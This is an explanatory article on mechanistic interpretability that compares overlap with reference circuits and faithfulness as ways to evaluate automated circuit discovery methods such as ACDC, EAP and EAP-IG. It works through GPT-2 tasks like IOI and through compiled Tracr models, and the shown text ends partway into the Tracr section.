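# When circuit discovery benchmarks disagree: overlap with a known circuit versus faithfulness

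## Circuits, overlap and faithfulness

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out, part by part, how a trained neural network computes its answers. Much of the field is about circuits. A circuit is a subgraph of a model's computational graph that researchers claim carries out a specific task, such as choosing the right name to end a sentence. Researchers found the early circuits slowly, by hand. Since 2023 they have written a growing number of algorithms that search for circuits automatically, and anyone who proposes such an algorithm has to show that it finds good circuits.

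Researchers usually evaluate a discovered circuit in two ways. Overlap measures how much the circuit shares with a reference circuit, which researchers either worked out by hand or built into the model. Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour on the task when the experimenter disables everything outside it, so it needs no reference. As one would expect, a circuit that scores well on one measure often scores well on the other. When it doesn't, the problem may be the discovered circuit, the reference, the way the experimenter disabled the rest of the model, or the score.

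### A transformer as a graph

Language models such as GPT-2 are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another's, and one MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small network that processes each position separately. The model then converts the last vector into logits, one number for every token in its vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits are more probable as the next token.

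The graph comes from how these components connect. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains that every head and every MLP adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, and every later component takes its input from that total. A component's input is therefore the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier components. Each term in the sum counts as an edge, a connection that carries one component's output to a later component's input, so every component has an edge to every later one, even many layers on.

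GPT-2 small, the model on which most circuit work has first tried its methods, has 12 layers with 12 heads and one MLP each, so 156 components. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges between these components, the input and the output. There are so many because a head has three inputs (its query, key and value), each with its own edge from every earlier component. Researchers can also define the graph more coarsely, with whole layers as nodes, or more finely, with single neurons or a separate node for each token position. They can compare two circuits edge by edge only if both use the same version of the graph.

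### Running a circuit alone

The standard example is indirect object identification, or IOI. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". They measured performance as the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. Over 100,000 such sentences, this logit difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A number that measures the behaviour of interest in this way is called the metric, written m.

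A clean input is a sentence that elicits the behaviour. The corrupted input has the same form but is changed so that the answer differs or is undetermined. For IOI, the corrupted sentence can use three different names ("When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to"), so there is no repeated name to rule out as the answer.

To run a circuit alone, the experimenter first runs the model on the corrupted input and stores the output of every component. The second run uses the clean input, and this time the experimenter assembles each component's input edge by edge. An edge inside the circuit carries whatever its sender has just computed. An edge outside the circuit carries the stored value from the corrupted run. Hanna and colleagues write the input to a component v as

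Σ [ i · z(u) + (1 − i) · z′(u) ], summed over all edges from u to v,

where i is 1 if the edge belongs to the circuit and 0 if it doesn't, z(u) is u's output in the current run, and z′(u) is its stored output. With every i at 1 this is the full model on the clean input. With every i at 0 it is the model on the corrupted input.

In that formula, z(u) is the value u computes during the second run, when some of u's own inputs may already be corrupted. A component inside the circuit can therefore behave differently than it does in the intact model, even though nobody has intervened on it directly. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this context distortion in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, and ask whether a high faithfulness score reflects recovery of the mechanism or just compatibility with the altered inputs.

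In a looser version of the test, the experimenter keeps or disables whole components. Wang and colleagues tested their circuit this way, head by head. Keeping a component also keeps all its outgoing edges, including those outside the circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) call this source-level evaluation, and they distinguish it from edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the edges that the discovery algorithm selected. A circuit can look better at the source level just because more of the model is still running.

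### What to put in place of the rest

Ablation is replacing an activation (the output of a component during a run) to remove its contribution. The procedure above uses resample ablation, which takes the replacement from a run on another input. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of prompts, and zero ablation uses a vector of zeros.

Zero ablation is the simplest method, but zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may rely on an earlier component's average output as a constant offset, and replacing that output with zero then breaks them for reasons unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results and used mean ablation instead.

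Averaging activations over a set of prompts keeps what the prompts share and discards what varies, so the choice of prompts determines what the ablation removes. Wang and colleagues averaged over the three-name sentences because an average over IOI sentences would still have contained the information that one name occurs twice, which is much of what the model needs to solve the task.

An advantage of resample ablation is that every replacement is a value the model produces on some input. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, prefer it because more interpretability projects had used it, and they cite a 2022 argument by Lawrence Chan and others that replacing activations with zeros or means takes a model too far from activations that can occur. But resampling removes only the information that differs between two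 prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the pair "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Swapping activations between the two will reveal components that handle Merkel or Biden. It won't reveal a component that only represents that the answer is a country, because that component works identically on both prompts and swapping its activations changes nothing.

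The same goes for IOI. If the corrupted sentence swaps the roles of John and Mary, a name is still repeated, so components outside the circuit that detect repetition itself may keep working. They can't if the corrupted sentence uses three different new names, because then no name is repeated. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) conclude in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the task a circuit has to perform depends on the ablation used to test it. Faithfulness is therefore always relative to an ablation, and a score is hard to interpret if the ablation isn't reported.

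### The faithfulness score

Metrics differ in scale from task to task, so researchers usually normalise. The version in MIB, a shared benchmark for interpretability methods that Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced, is

faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty)),

where m(C) is the metric with only circuit C running, m(model) is the metric for the full model, and m(empty) is the metric when the experimenter ablates everything. A score of 0 means the circuit recovers nothing beyond what the fully ablated model already does. A score of 1 means the circuit reaches the same value of m as the full model.

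Wang and colleagues reported that the logit difference for their IOI circuit of 26 attention heads was 0.46 below the model's 3.56, which makes it 3.10, or 87% of the model's value. They divided by the model's score without first subtracting m(empty), so their percentage equals the normalised score only where m(empty) is zero.

The faithfulness score can fall below 0 or rise above 1. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a score of −0.85 for an IOI circuit in GPT-2 that keeps 5% of the edges and was discovered and tested on sentences with three people. A negative score on this task means that the circuit favours the wrong name more than the fully ablated model does. Scores above 1 are possible because some components lower the model's performance. Wang and colleagues, for example, found heads that reliably push against the correct name, and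 a circuit that leaves out such heads can outperform the full model.

Faithfulness scores also depend on how they are averaged across prompts. Suppose that on one prompt the full model beats the ablated model by 4 logits and the circuit beats it by 3.6, while on another prompt the differences are 0.1 and −0.1. The two ratios are 0.9 and −1, and their average is −0.05, which looks like total failure. If the experimenter sums the numerators and denominators first, the ratio is 3.5/4.1, or 0.85. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) favours the ratio of sums, partly because discovery algorithms themselves add up edge scores across prompts, and treats the extreme values on prompts with tiny denominators as an artefact of the metric. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which looks for circuits in Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2, instead computes the score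 for each prompt pair and then averages. It keeps the smallest circuit that reaches 85%, the threshold that Hanna and colleagues had used on GPT-2.

Some researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead of the ratio. It measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is 0 when the circuit and the model give every possible next token the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities differ more. KL divergence works for any task and doesn't require choosing two answers to compare. It is also stricter in one respect, because it counts differences on all tokens, and a circuit can match the model's gap between "Mary" and "John" exactly while assigning quite different probabilities to other tokens.

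### Overlap measures

Conmy and colleagues measure overlap by treating circuit discovery as a classification problem. The discovery method must classify each edge of the model as inside or outside the reference circuit.

Precision is the share of discovered edges that belong to the reference. Recall is the share of reference edges that the method discovered. Intersection over union (IoU) combines the two by dividing the number of edges in both circuits by the number in at least one. It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no common edge. Researchers can compute all three measures over nodes instead of edges, which is more lenient because two circuits may use the same heads but connect them differently.

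These measures require a finished circuit, but a method's cut-off for including edges is often arbitrary. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a single cut-off because it uses the method's ranking of the edges. The curve plots the share of reference edges found against the share of other edges wrongly included, as the cut-off moves from strict to lax. The area under it equals the probability that the method scores a random reference edge above a random non-reference edge. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

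A method can have a high AUROC and still find a poor circuit, because reference circuits are small relative to the full graph. The IOI reference circuit of Conmy and colleagues contains 1,041 of the graph's roughly 32,000 edges. If a method, at some cut-off, includes 90% of the reference edges and only 5% of the others, that point lies near the ideal corner of the ROC curve. But the resulting circuit has about 940 correct edges and 1,550 incorrect ones, so its precision is only about 38%.

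Circuit discovery aims to find the parts the model uses, and overlap with a reference circuit directly checks whether a method found them. Overlap also penalises padding, since every superfluous edge lowers precision. However, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) point out in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that nobody can compute overlap for a task that isn't yet understood, and that circuits found by humans have errors of their own. Conmy and colleagues likewise say that the people who drew up their "ground truth" circuits probably included needless edges and missed important ones.

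Faithfulness has neither problem. It measures whether the parts a method found suffice for the behaviour, and it works on any task with a metric. Hanna and colleagues hold that faithfulness is what justifies studying a circuit in place of the model, since conclusions from an unfaithful circuit may not describe anything the model does. But faithfulness alone is too easy to satisfy, because the whole model is perfectly faithful to itself. It is informative only when considered with size, so comparisons fix the number of edges or, as in MIB, aggregate the score over many circuit sizes.

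### How the discovery methods work

Most methods build on activation patching, which replaces one activation with its value from another input and measures the effect on the metric m. An edge's score is the change in m when that edge is patched with its corrupted value. This requires a separate run of the model for every edge.

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), an algorithm by Conmy and colleagues, starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output. It removes one edge at a time, measures how much this increases the difference between the remaining graph's output and the model's, and leaves the edge out if the increase is below a chosen threshold.

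Edge attribution patching (EAP), from Syed and colleagues, estimates all the patching scores at once from gradients, which measure how fast the metric changes as an activation changes. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The researcher then keeps the edges with the largest scores.

Hanna and colleagues refined EAP by adding integrated gradients (EAP-IG). The gradient at the clean input alone can be zero for an edge that matters, so EAP-IG averages the gradients over several blends of the corrupted and clean inputs. Their experiments used five blends.

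Subnetwork Probing learns the circuit by gradient descent. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) devised it in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* to test what a language model encodes about grammar. They trained a mask over the model's weights, with a penalty for every weight the mask leaves on. Conmy and colleagues adapted it to circuits by training the mask to match the full model's output and by using corrupted activations where the original method used zeros.

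### A toy example with both disagreements

Overlap and faithfulness can disagree in both directions even in a network of six edges. Path p has four edges and runs from the input through components A, B and C to the output. Path q has two edges and runs from the input through D to the output. Each path carries 1 on a clean input and 0 on a corrupted one, and the output is min(1, p + q). The metric m is the output, so m(model) = min(1, 2) = 1 and, under resample ablation, m(empty) = 0. Suppose a researcher has found path p and published it as the reference.

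| Circuit | Precision | Recall | IoU | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p without its first edge | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| q | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| p (the reference) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| p and q together | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |

The truncated path has every edge of p except the one from the input to A. It scores well on overlap because it has three of the four correct edges and no wrong ones. But A now receives the corrupted value 0 and passes it on to B and C. Since q is outside the circuit and also carries 0, the output is 0. The discovered circuit is at fault here, and overlap understates the fault because it weights every edge equally, even though losing any one edge breaks the whole path.

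Path q shares nothing with the reference but reproduces the output perfectly. The reference is at fault because it lists only one of the two routes that the network uses. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses the term "strong circuit non-uniqueness" for cases like this, where two faithful circuits have little overlap.

Discovery methods also have trouble with this network. Activation patching on single edges gives all six edges a score of 0, because corrupting either path leaves the other delivering a 1. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same problem for any two components joined by an OR. EAP also scores all six at 0, because the gradient of min(1, p + q) is zero at p + q = 2. EAP-IG also takes gradients at weaker inputs, where p + q is below 1, and gives all six edges the same non-zero score.

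The circuit ACDC returns depends on which edge it tests first. If it starts with the edge from C to the output, it removes that edge because doing so doesn't reduce faithfulness, and then removes the rest of p. The edge from D is then necessary, so ACDC returns q, and recall is 0. If it starts with the edge from D, it returns p, and recall is 1. Faithfulness is 1 both times. Conmy and colleagues found that the order of removal changed their results in one of their experiments.

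The choice of ablation can also make faithfulness undefined in the toy example. Zero ablation happens to match resampling here because the corrupted value is 0. But with mean ablation over a set of prompts that is half clean and half corrupted, each path's average is 0.5. The fully ablated network then outputs min(1, 0.5 + 0.5) = 1, and the faithfulness formula divides by zero.

Neither p nor q is a complete circuit. A complete circuit contains every component the model uses for the task, including those that lower its performance. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with their own example, a model with two parallel circuits joined by an OR. They test completeness by removing the same set K of components from the circuit and from the full model. The two must still perform alike for every possible K. Removing path p from both in the toy model leaves the circuit p with nothing, so it outputs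 0, while the full model still has q and outputs 1.

GPT-2 has something like this redundancy. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the heads that copy the right name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads copied the name instead. They included these backup heads in their circuit. A smaller circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that lower the right name's logit, came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, while the full circuit was off by 0.46. But the smaller circuit failed the completeness test more easily. The full circuit also failed when the sets K were chosen to do the most damage, with the gap between circuit and model growing to as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

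The number of possible sets K grows exponentially with the size of the circuit, so nobody can run the full completeness test on a circuit this large. Hanna and colleagues suggest that overlap might better measure completeness than faithfulness, provided the reference circuit is complete. That is a strong assumption for circuits that humans worked out in trained models.

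## Human-annotated circuits in GPT-2 as the reference

When Conmy and colleagues introduced ACDC in 2023, researchers had traced only a handful of circuits from input to output. Three of these were in trained language models, and they became the reference for evaluating automatic methods. The first is the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. The second, Greater-Than, is in the same model and completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. The third, Docstring, is in a four-layer model without MLPs, trained on text and Python code, and predicts which function argument a docstring should describe next.

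### How ACDC and EAP scored

ACDC agreed well with the human-annotated circuits. With resample ablation and KL divergence, its AUROC over edges was 0.87 on IOI, 0.85 on Greater-Than and 0.98 on Docstring. Subnetwork Probing scored 0.82, 0.81 and 0.94 on the same tasks. One ACDC run on Greater-Than kept 68 edges, all in the annotated circuit, and one on IOI kept nine heads, all among the 26 in the annotated circuit.

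However, the scores depended heavily on the settings. When ACDC pruned edges by their effect on the task metric instead of KL divergence, its AUROC dropped to 0.59 on IOI and to 0.46, no better than chance, on Greater-Than. With KL divergence and zero ablation, its AUROC on IOI was 0.54. ACDC also tended to miss the IOI heads that make the correct name less likely. It found them only at very low thresholds, along with many heads that the annotation doesn't include.

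Syed and colleagues graded EAP on the same three circuits, and it had a higher AUROC than ACDC on two of them. They were surprised because EAP only approximates the patching effects that ACDC measures directly, and does so poorly. On Docstring, the R² between EAP's scores and the true activation-patching scores was 0.27.

The edge lists behind these numbers depended partly on convention. The annotated IOI circuit is a diagram of groups of heads with arrows between them. To get edges, Conmy and colleagues connected every member of one group to every member of the next, which gave 1,041 edges. For Greater-Than, the annotation included all earlier connections into the queries of certain heads. These would have made up more than half of the circuit, so Conmy and colleagues kept only the ones from early MLPs.

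They also ran the three reference circuits on their own:

| Task | Edges in the reference | ACDC's AUROC | Metric, full model | Metric, reference circuit | KL divergence from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 1,041 | 0.87 | 4.11 | 3.24 | 0.44 |
| Greater-Than | 262 | 0.85 | 84% | 72% | 0.08 |
| Docstring | 37 | 0.98 | 0.48 | −1.6 | 1.1 |

The metric is a logit difference for IOI and Docstring and a probability difference for Greater-Than. ACDC recovered the Docstring circuit best, but that circuit is the least faithful of the three. The full model's logit is slightly higher for the right argument, while the reference circuit's is 1.6 higher for a wrong one. An ACDC circuit with 34 edges closely matched the reference and did about as badly, with a logit difference of −1.7. Another ACDC circuit, with 98 edges, had a logit difference of 0.32.

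In the Docstring case, the fault lies with the reference circuit. Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak, who worked it out, listed the connections they thought most important but had no software for testing a circuit edge by edge. In 2026, Geng and colleagues found that this reference scored only 34% on held-out prompts, and that several methods produced circuits of the same size that scored higher.

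### Why a flat gradient hides an important edge

Hanna and colleagues approached the problem from the other side in 2024. They asked whether EAP's circuits, which overlapped well with the annotated ones, were faithful. EAP scores the edge from u to v as

(z′(u) − z(u)) · ∇ᵥL(x),

where z(u) and z′(u) are u's outputs on the clean and corrupted inputs. L is a loss, usually the metric multiplied by −1, and ∇ᵥL(x) is its gradient with respect to v's input when the model runs on the clean input x. This is a first-order Taylor approximation. It multiplies the distance the activation would move by the slope of the loss at the starting point, and assumes that the slope stays the same all the way.

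Suppose an edge carries a = 1 on the clean input and a = 0 on the corrupted one, and the loss is −min(1, 2a). Corrupting the edge raises the loss from −1 to 0, so activation patching gives it a score of 1. But the loss is flat for every a above 0.5, so the gradient at a = 1 is 0 and the EAP score is also 0. Patching single edges works in this example and only the approximation fails, whereas both failed in the earlier toy network of two parallel paths.

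EAP-IG replaces the single gradient with an average over K points between the two inputs:

(z′(u) − z(u)) · (1/K) Σ ∇ᵥL(x′ + (k/K)(x − x′)), summed over k = 1, …, K.

In this formula, x and x′ are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, since the model can run on a blend of vectors but not on a blend of words. With K = 1, the formula reduces to EAP. In the example, with K = 5 and an activation that changes linearly with a, the gradients are −2 at a = 0.2 and 0.4, and 0 at the other three points. Multiplying their average, −0.8, by the change in activation, −1, gives a score of 0.8, close to the true value.

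The averaging also makes KL divergence usable as the loss, because the gradient isn't zero at the blended inputs. On the clean input, the unmodified model's divergence from itself is zero, which is the minimum, so the gradient is zero for every edge and EAP can't rank them.

With five steps, EAP-IG takes about five times as long as EAP, and three steps would probably have been enough. Hanna and colleagues also tried averaging the gradients at the clean and corrupted inputs, with no blends in between. EAP-IG beat this simpler method on only one of their six tasks.

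### Six tasks on GPT-2 small

| Task | Clean prompt | Answer that m rewards | Change in the corrupted prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a bottle of milk to | Mary | a third name replaces the second "John" |
| Gender-Bias | The nurse said that | she | "man" replaces "nurse" |
| Greater-Than | The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17 | 42 to 99 | the first year ends in 01 |
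| Capital–Country | Tirana, the capital of | Albania | another capital |
| Subject–verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet | are, have | "key" replaces "keys" |
| Hypernymy | diamonds, and other | gems, gemstones | an example from another category |

For each task, Hanna and colleagues scored every edge with EAP, with EAP-IG and with activation patching. Starting from the output, they built circuits by repeatedly adding the edge with the largest absolute score among those leading into the circuit. They tried circuits of up to 1,000 edges, or up to 2,000 if none of those was faithful. They removed dead ends and measured faithfulness with resample ablation. The activation-patching circuits show what EAP could achieve if its approximation were exact.

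EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on all six tasks. The advantage was about 0.1 for small circuits on Greater-Than and at least 0.2 at every size on Capital–Country. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. On IOI, both methods levelled off at around 0.6, while activation patching quickly passed 0.8.

On Hypernymy, EAP-IG with KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit of 2,000 edges, while an EAP circuit of the same size reached only half that faithfulness. Neither of the circuits built from real patching scores did as well as the EAP-IG circuit, and Hanna and colleagues treat this result with caution. The EAP-IG circuit may have scored so high because it left out heads that lower the model's performance, which would make it faithful but incomplete.

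EAP-IG's ranking agreed better than EAP's with the activation-patching ranking only among the top 50 or so edges. Across all edges it agreed less well, and its errors on individual edges were about as large as EAP's, so its advantage doesn't come from more accurate scores overall. Most of GPT-2's edges hardly matter to any one task, so a measure that counts them all equally can rank the worse method higher.

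### High overlap without faithfulness

The annotated circuits give the clearest evidence that overlap and faithfulness can disagree within a single task. Hanna and colleagues found that the smallest EAP circuit for IOI containing at least 90% of the annotated circuit's nodes had a faithfulness of 0%. The corresponding circuit for Greater-Than reached 51%.

The references are probably not the cause, since both do far better when run on their own. The discovered circuits had nearly all the right nodes and still didn't work. Node recall doesn't measure how the nodes are connected. It also doesn't penalize a missing MLP if the reference has none, and the IOI annotation covers only attention heads. Either wrong connections or missing MLPs could produce the 0%, but Hanna and colleagues don't identify the cause.

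Hanna and colleagues found a likely cause on subject–verb agreement. Nobody had annotated a circuit for this task, so they compared the EAP and EAP-IG circuits with the one from activation patching. At about 250 edges and above, EAP's circuit overlapped with it more than EAP-IG's did, in both nodes and edges. But at about 250 edges, EAP's circuit was unfaithful, while the other two had good faithfulness. They think this is because EAP's circuit lacked the edge from the input to MLP 0, the MLP in the first layer. Without this edge, MLP 0 receives the embedding of the corrupted noun, "key" instead of "keys", and passes the results on to the rest of the circuit. The missing edge has little effect on an overlap score because it is only one of about 250.

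Overlap was a poor guide to whether a particular circuit worked, but it roughly agreed with faithfulness on which method was better. EAP-IG had better precision and recall than EAP against the Greater-Than annotation, and was also more faithful on that task. On IOI, the two methods recovered the annotated edges about equally well and were about equally faithful.

### Comparing circuits across tasks

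Researchers also use overlap to judge whether a model solves two tasks in the same way. To test this, Hanna and colleagues took the smallest circuit that was at least 85% faithful for each task and ran it on every other task. They added three tasks they expected to resemble the existing ones: two variants of Greater-Than, one with prices and one with number sequences, and Country–Capital, which reverses Capital–Country. Without these, there might have been no pair of tasks whose circuits worked for each other, and the test could not have shown whether overlap predicts when they do.

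Overall, overlap predicted cross-task faithfulness well, with a correlation of 0.86 for node IoU and 0.83 for edge IoU. A linear regression on node overlap explained 74% of the variance, and adding edge overlap didn't improve the fit.

But much of this strength comes from easy cases. Most pairs of unrelated tasks had low overlap, with edge IoUs often between 0.05 and 0.15, and near-zero faithfulness. The variants of Greater-Than had node IoUs of at least 0.6, and their circuits worked on each other's tasks. Any reasonable measure would separate these two groups, and Hanna and colleagues had added tasks specifically to get the second group.

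The prediction failed at intermediate overlap. The circuits for Hypernymy and Capital–Country have a node IoU of 0.58. The Hypernymy circuit has a faithfulness of 0.61 on Capital–Country, but the Capital–Country circuit has a faithfulness of only 0.20 on Hypernymy. The circuits for the price and sequence variants of Greater-Than have a similar node IoU, 0.64, but each is highly faithful on the other's task.

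IoU is symmetric, so any formula based on it must predict the same faithfulness in both directions and can't capture a difference like the one between 0.61 and 0.20. The best single prediction here is about 0.4, which is wrong by 0.2 each way. Faithfulness can differ by direction because it depends on whether the circuit contains what the other task needs, and the Hypernymy circuit is much larger than the others. If a circuit of 100 nodes contains all 58 nodes of a smaller one, their IoU is 0.58. The large circuit can do everything the small one does, but the small one lacks 42 nodes that the large one's task may need.

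Recall depends on which circuit is the reference. In this example it is 1 in one direction and 0.58 in the other. When Hanna and colleagues tried recall, it reflected the Hypernymy circuit's coverage of many of the others, but it also introduced new errors, such as overestimating the similarity between Hypernymy and the Greater-Than tasks. Recall also counts every node or edge equally, so a circuit can have high recall and still lack a crucial connection.

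They propose a weighted graph edit distance. An edit distance counts the edges that must be added or deleted to turn one graph into another. This version would weight each edge by its importance score, so missing the edge from the input to MLP 0 would add far more to the distance than missing a marginal one. They didn't test this metric, and using it would require researchers to publish edge scores along with their circuits.

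Weighting would probably help with subject–verb agreement. It is less clear that it would help with Hypernymy and Capital–Country, because an ordinary edit distance is symmetric too. The weights would have to come from the task the circuit is run on. Scores from patching single edges would also give no weight to redundant paths, as in the earlier toy network.

### Re-measuring the IOI circuit

In 2024, Miller and colleagues retested the IOI annotation, which has so far served as a fixed standard, and found that its 87% faithfulness score depends heavily on the protocol. Wang and colleagues had mean-ablated whole heads and let each head operate only at the token positions where they believed it mattered. Changing any of these choices changed the score, and some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%.

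Testing edges instead of whole heads raised the score substantially, and testing edges at specific token positions gave a median well over 100%. Miller and colleagues find this result worrying because that last test best matches what Wang and colleagues claimed about the circuit. The score rose, so the extra connections that the whole-head test leaves active must, on balance, have lowered the logit difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues found the opposite effect in Pythia models on a copying task, where keeping all outgoing edges raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

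The IOI faithfulness score was also lower with resample ablation than with mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads. Ignoring the specified token positions lowered the score too. The score rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the mean.

Scores also varied widely between prompts, which the average obscured. The circuit did better on sentences in which the repeated name comes first ("John and Mary … John") than when it comes second ("Mary and John … John"). Some individual prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour on average but not on many individual examples.

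Other circuits showed similar problems. The Docstring circuit did much worse under resample ablation of edges than under mean ablation. A circuit in Pythia-2.8B that recalls which sport an athlete plays got 0% of answers right under resample ablation and far more under mean ablation. This doesn't refute the circuit's discoverers, who only wanted to locate where the model looks up the fact.

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit by path patching and tested it by mean-ablating heads at particular positions, while ACDC resamples edges at all positions. This makes overlap harder to interpret, because a mismatch between an ACDC circuit and the annotation may be an error by ACDC or may result from the slightly different things the two methods test. Miller and colleagues warn that overlap can mislead whenever the reference comes from another ablation method, and they demonstrate this with compiled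 models, where the correct circuit is known.

### What later work has confirmed and revised

GPT-2 small dates from 2019, so it matters whether these results hold for other models. Hanna and colleagues repeated the comparison of EAP and EAP-IG on GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B. EAP-IG was again more faithful wherever the two clearly differed. The total failure on subject–verb agreement disappeared, but they didn't test very small circuits in these models or repeat the comparison between overlap and faithfulness.

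The gap between sentence orders has reappeared on GPT-2. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports that EAP circuits discovered on four kinds of IOI sentence all scored higher on test sentences where the repeated name came first. Their faithfulness on that order was still low, ranging from −0.02 to 0.20 even with 5% of the model's edges.

Other researchers have since found that greater overlap between circuits does not always come with better transfer between tasks. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) compares circuits for operations on sequences. The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting had node IoUs between 0.36 and 0.42, while most pairs had IoUs between 0.20 and 0.30. About 60% of the smaller circuit's nodes were also in the larger one. Yet these three circuits did worse on other tasks than the rest did.

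In the most direct follow-up on recent models, *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) used EAP-IG to find circuits for ten tasks in five models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 families. Edge IoU was generally low, and cross-task faithfulness showed the differences between pairs of tasks more clearly. Their explanation, similar to that of Hanna and colleagues, is that a few edges may have a large effect in several tasks, so counting shared edges understates their importance. Low overlap therefore needn't mean that two mechanisms are independent.

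The results from Kisako and colleagues also support the idea that large circuits transfer more easily. When every circuit had 2.5% of the edges, a circuit for spelling out a sum in words could also calculate sums reasonably well. When they cut each circuit to the smallest version that was 85% faithful on its own task, transfer to other tasks fell. It fell especially for the spelling circuits, which had probably contained edges that weren't necessary for their own task.

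Node overlap looks even less informative in newer models than it did in GPT-2. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) confirms on Gemma 3 that circuits for different tasks share many more nodes than edges. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studied six tasks in five models, with heads and MLPs as the nodes. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average IoU of 0.56, while EAP-IG and relevance patching, another attribution method, found circuits for the same task with an IoU of only 0.23.

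In Hanna and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, a node IoU near 0.6 was a sign that two tasks were related. Li and Subramani also zero-ablated the circuits and measured how much accuracy fell. With EAP-IG, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. This ablation tests whether a circuit is necessary, not whether it is sufficient, so the result isn't a faithfulness score. But it suggests that two circuits can share most of their nodes simply because both contain MLPs that the model needs for almost everything.

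Researchers still use the GPT-2 annotations to grade new methods. *IBCircuit* (2026) presents a discovery method and first tests whether the method can reproduce the published circuits for IOI and Greater-Than. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, checks its six discovery algorithms against the annotated IOI heads to make sure they find the right components and not just a subgraph that scores well. It reports patching and ablation scores alongside the overlap.

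## Compiled Tracr models, where the reference depends on the ablation

When a discovered circuit differs from a GPT-2 annotation, the annotation may be wrong. Researchers can avoid this doubt by choosing the algorithm first and then building a transformer that runs it. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of such a transformer, without any training. The first circuit discovery results on Tracr models were poor, and much of the problem was in the reference circuit, even though the algorithm was known.

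### From a program to weights

Users write Tracr programs in RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), which Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed in 2021 around the operations a transformer can perform. Most RASP variables hold one value for each position in the input. The two built-in ones, tokens and indices, hold the token and the position number.

An elementwise operation changes the value at each position separately, as an MLP does. Two other operations, select and aggregate, together move information between positions, as an attention head does. Select compares two variables to mark which positions each position should draw on. Aggregate then averages a variable over the marked positions. For example, if the values are 10, 20 and 30 and the first two are marked for a position, that position receives 15.

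The X-Proportion program computes, at each position, the share of tokens so far that are "x". It has three lines:

| Line | Where it runs in the transformer | Result for the input x, a, c, x |
|---|---|---|
| is_x = (tokens == "x") | first-layer MLP | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| prevs = select(indices, indices, <=) | attention pattern of the second-layer head | each position marks itself and all earlier ones |
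| frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x) | output of the second-layer head | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |

To compile a program, Tracr first turns it into a graph of operations and lists every value each variable could take. The list is finite because the vocabulary and input length are limited. Tracr then translates each operation into an MLP or an attention head from a library of hand-designed blocks, and places the blocks in layers so that each one comes after those it depends on. Every variable gets its own dimensions in the residual stream. Finally, Tracr writes out the weight matrices.

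The softmax in attention never gives a position a weight of exactly zero, so Tracr multiplies the attention scores by 100 to make the positions the program marks share nearly all the weight equally. It also requires every input to start with a special token, which a head attends to when the program marks no position.

The X-Proportion model's residual stream has only 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input embedding, one holds is_x, and one holds the answer. Researchers can therefore say what every number in the model represents, which nobody can do for GPT-2.

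### An edge that carries only positions

The X-Proportion model has two layers, each with one attention head and one MLP. The first head and the last MLP do nothing, and exist only because the architecture alternates between attention heads and MLPs. The four remaining nodes are the input, MLP 0, the second-layer head (Attn 1.0) and the output.

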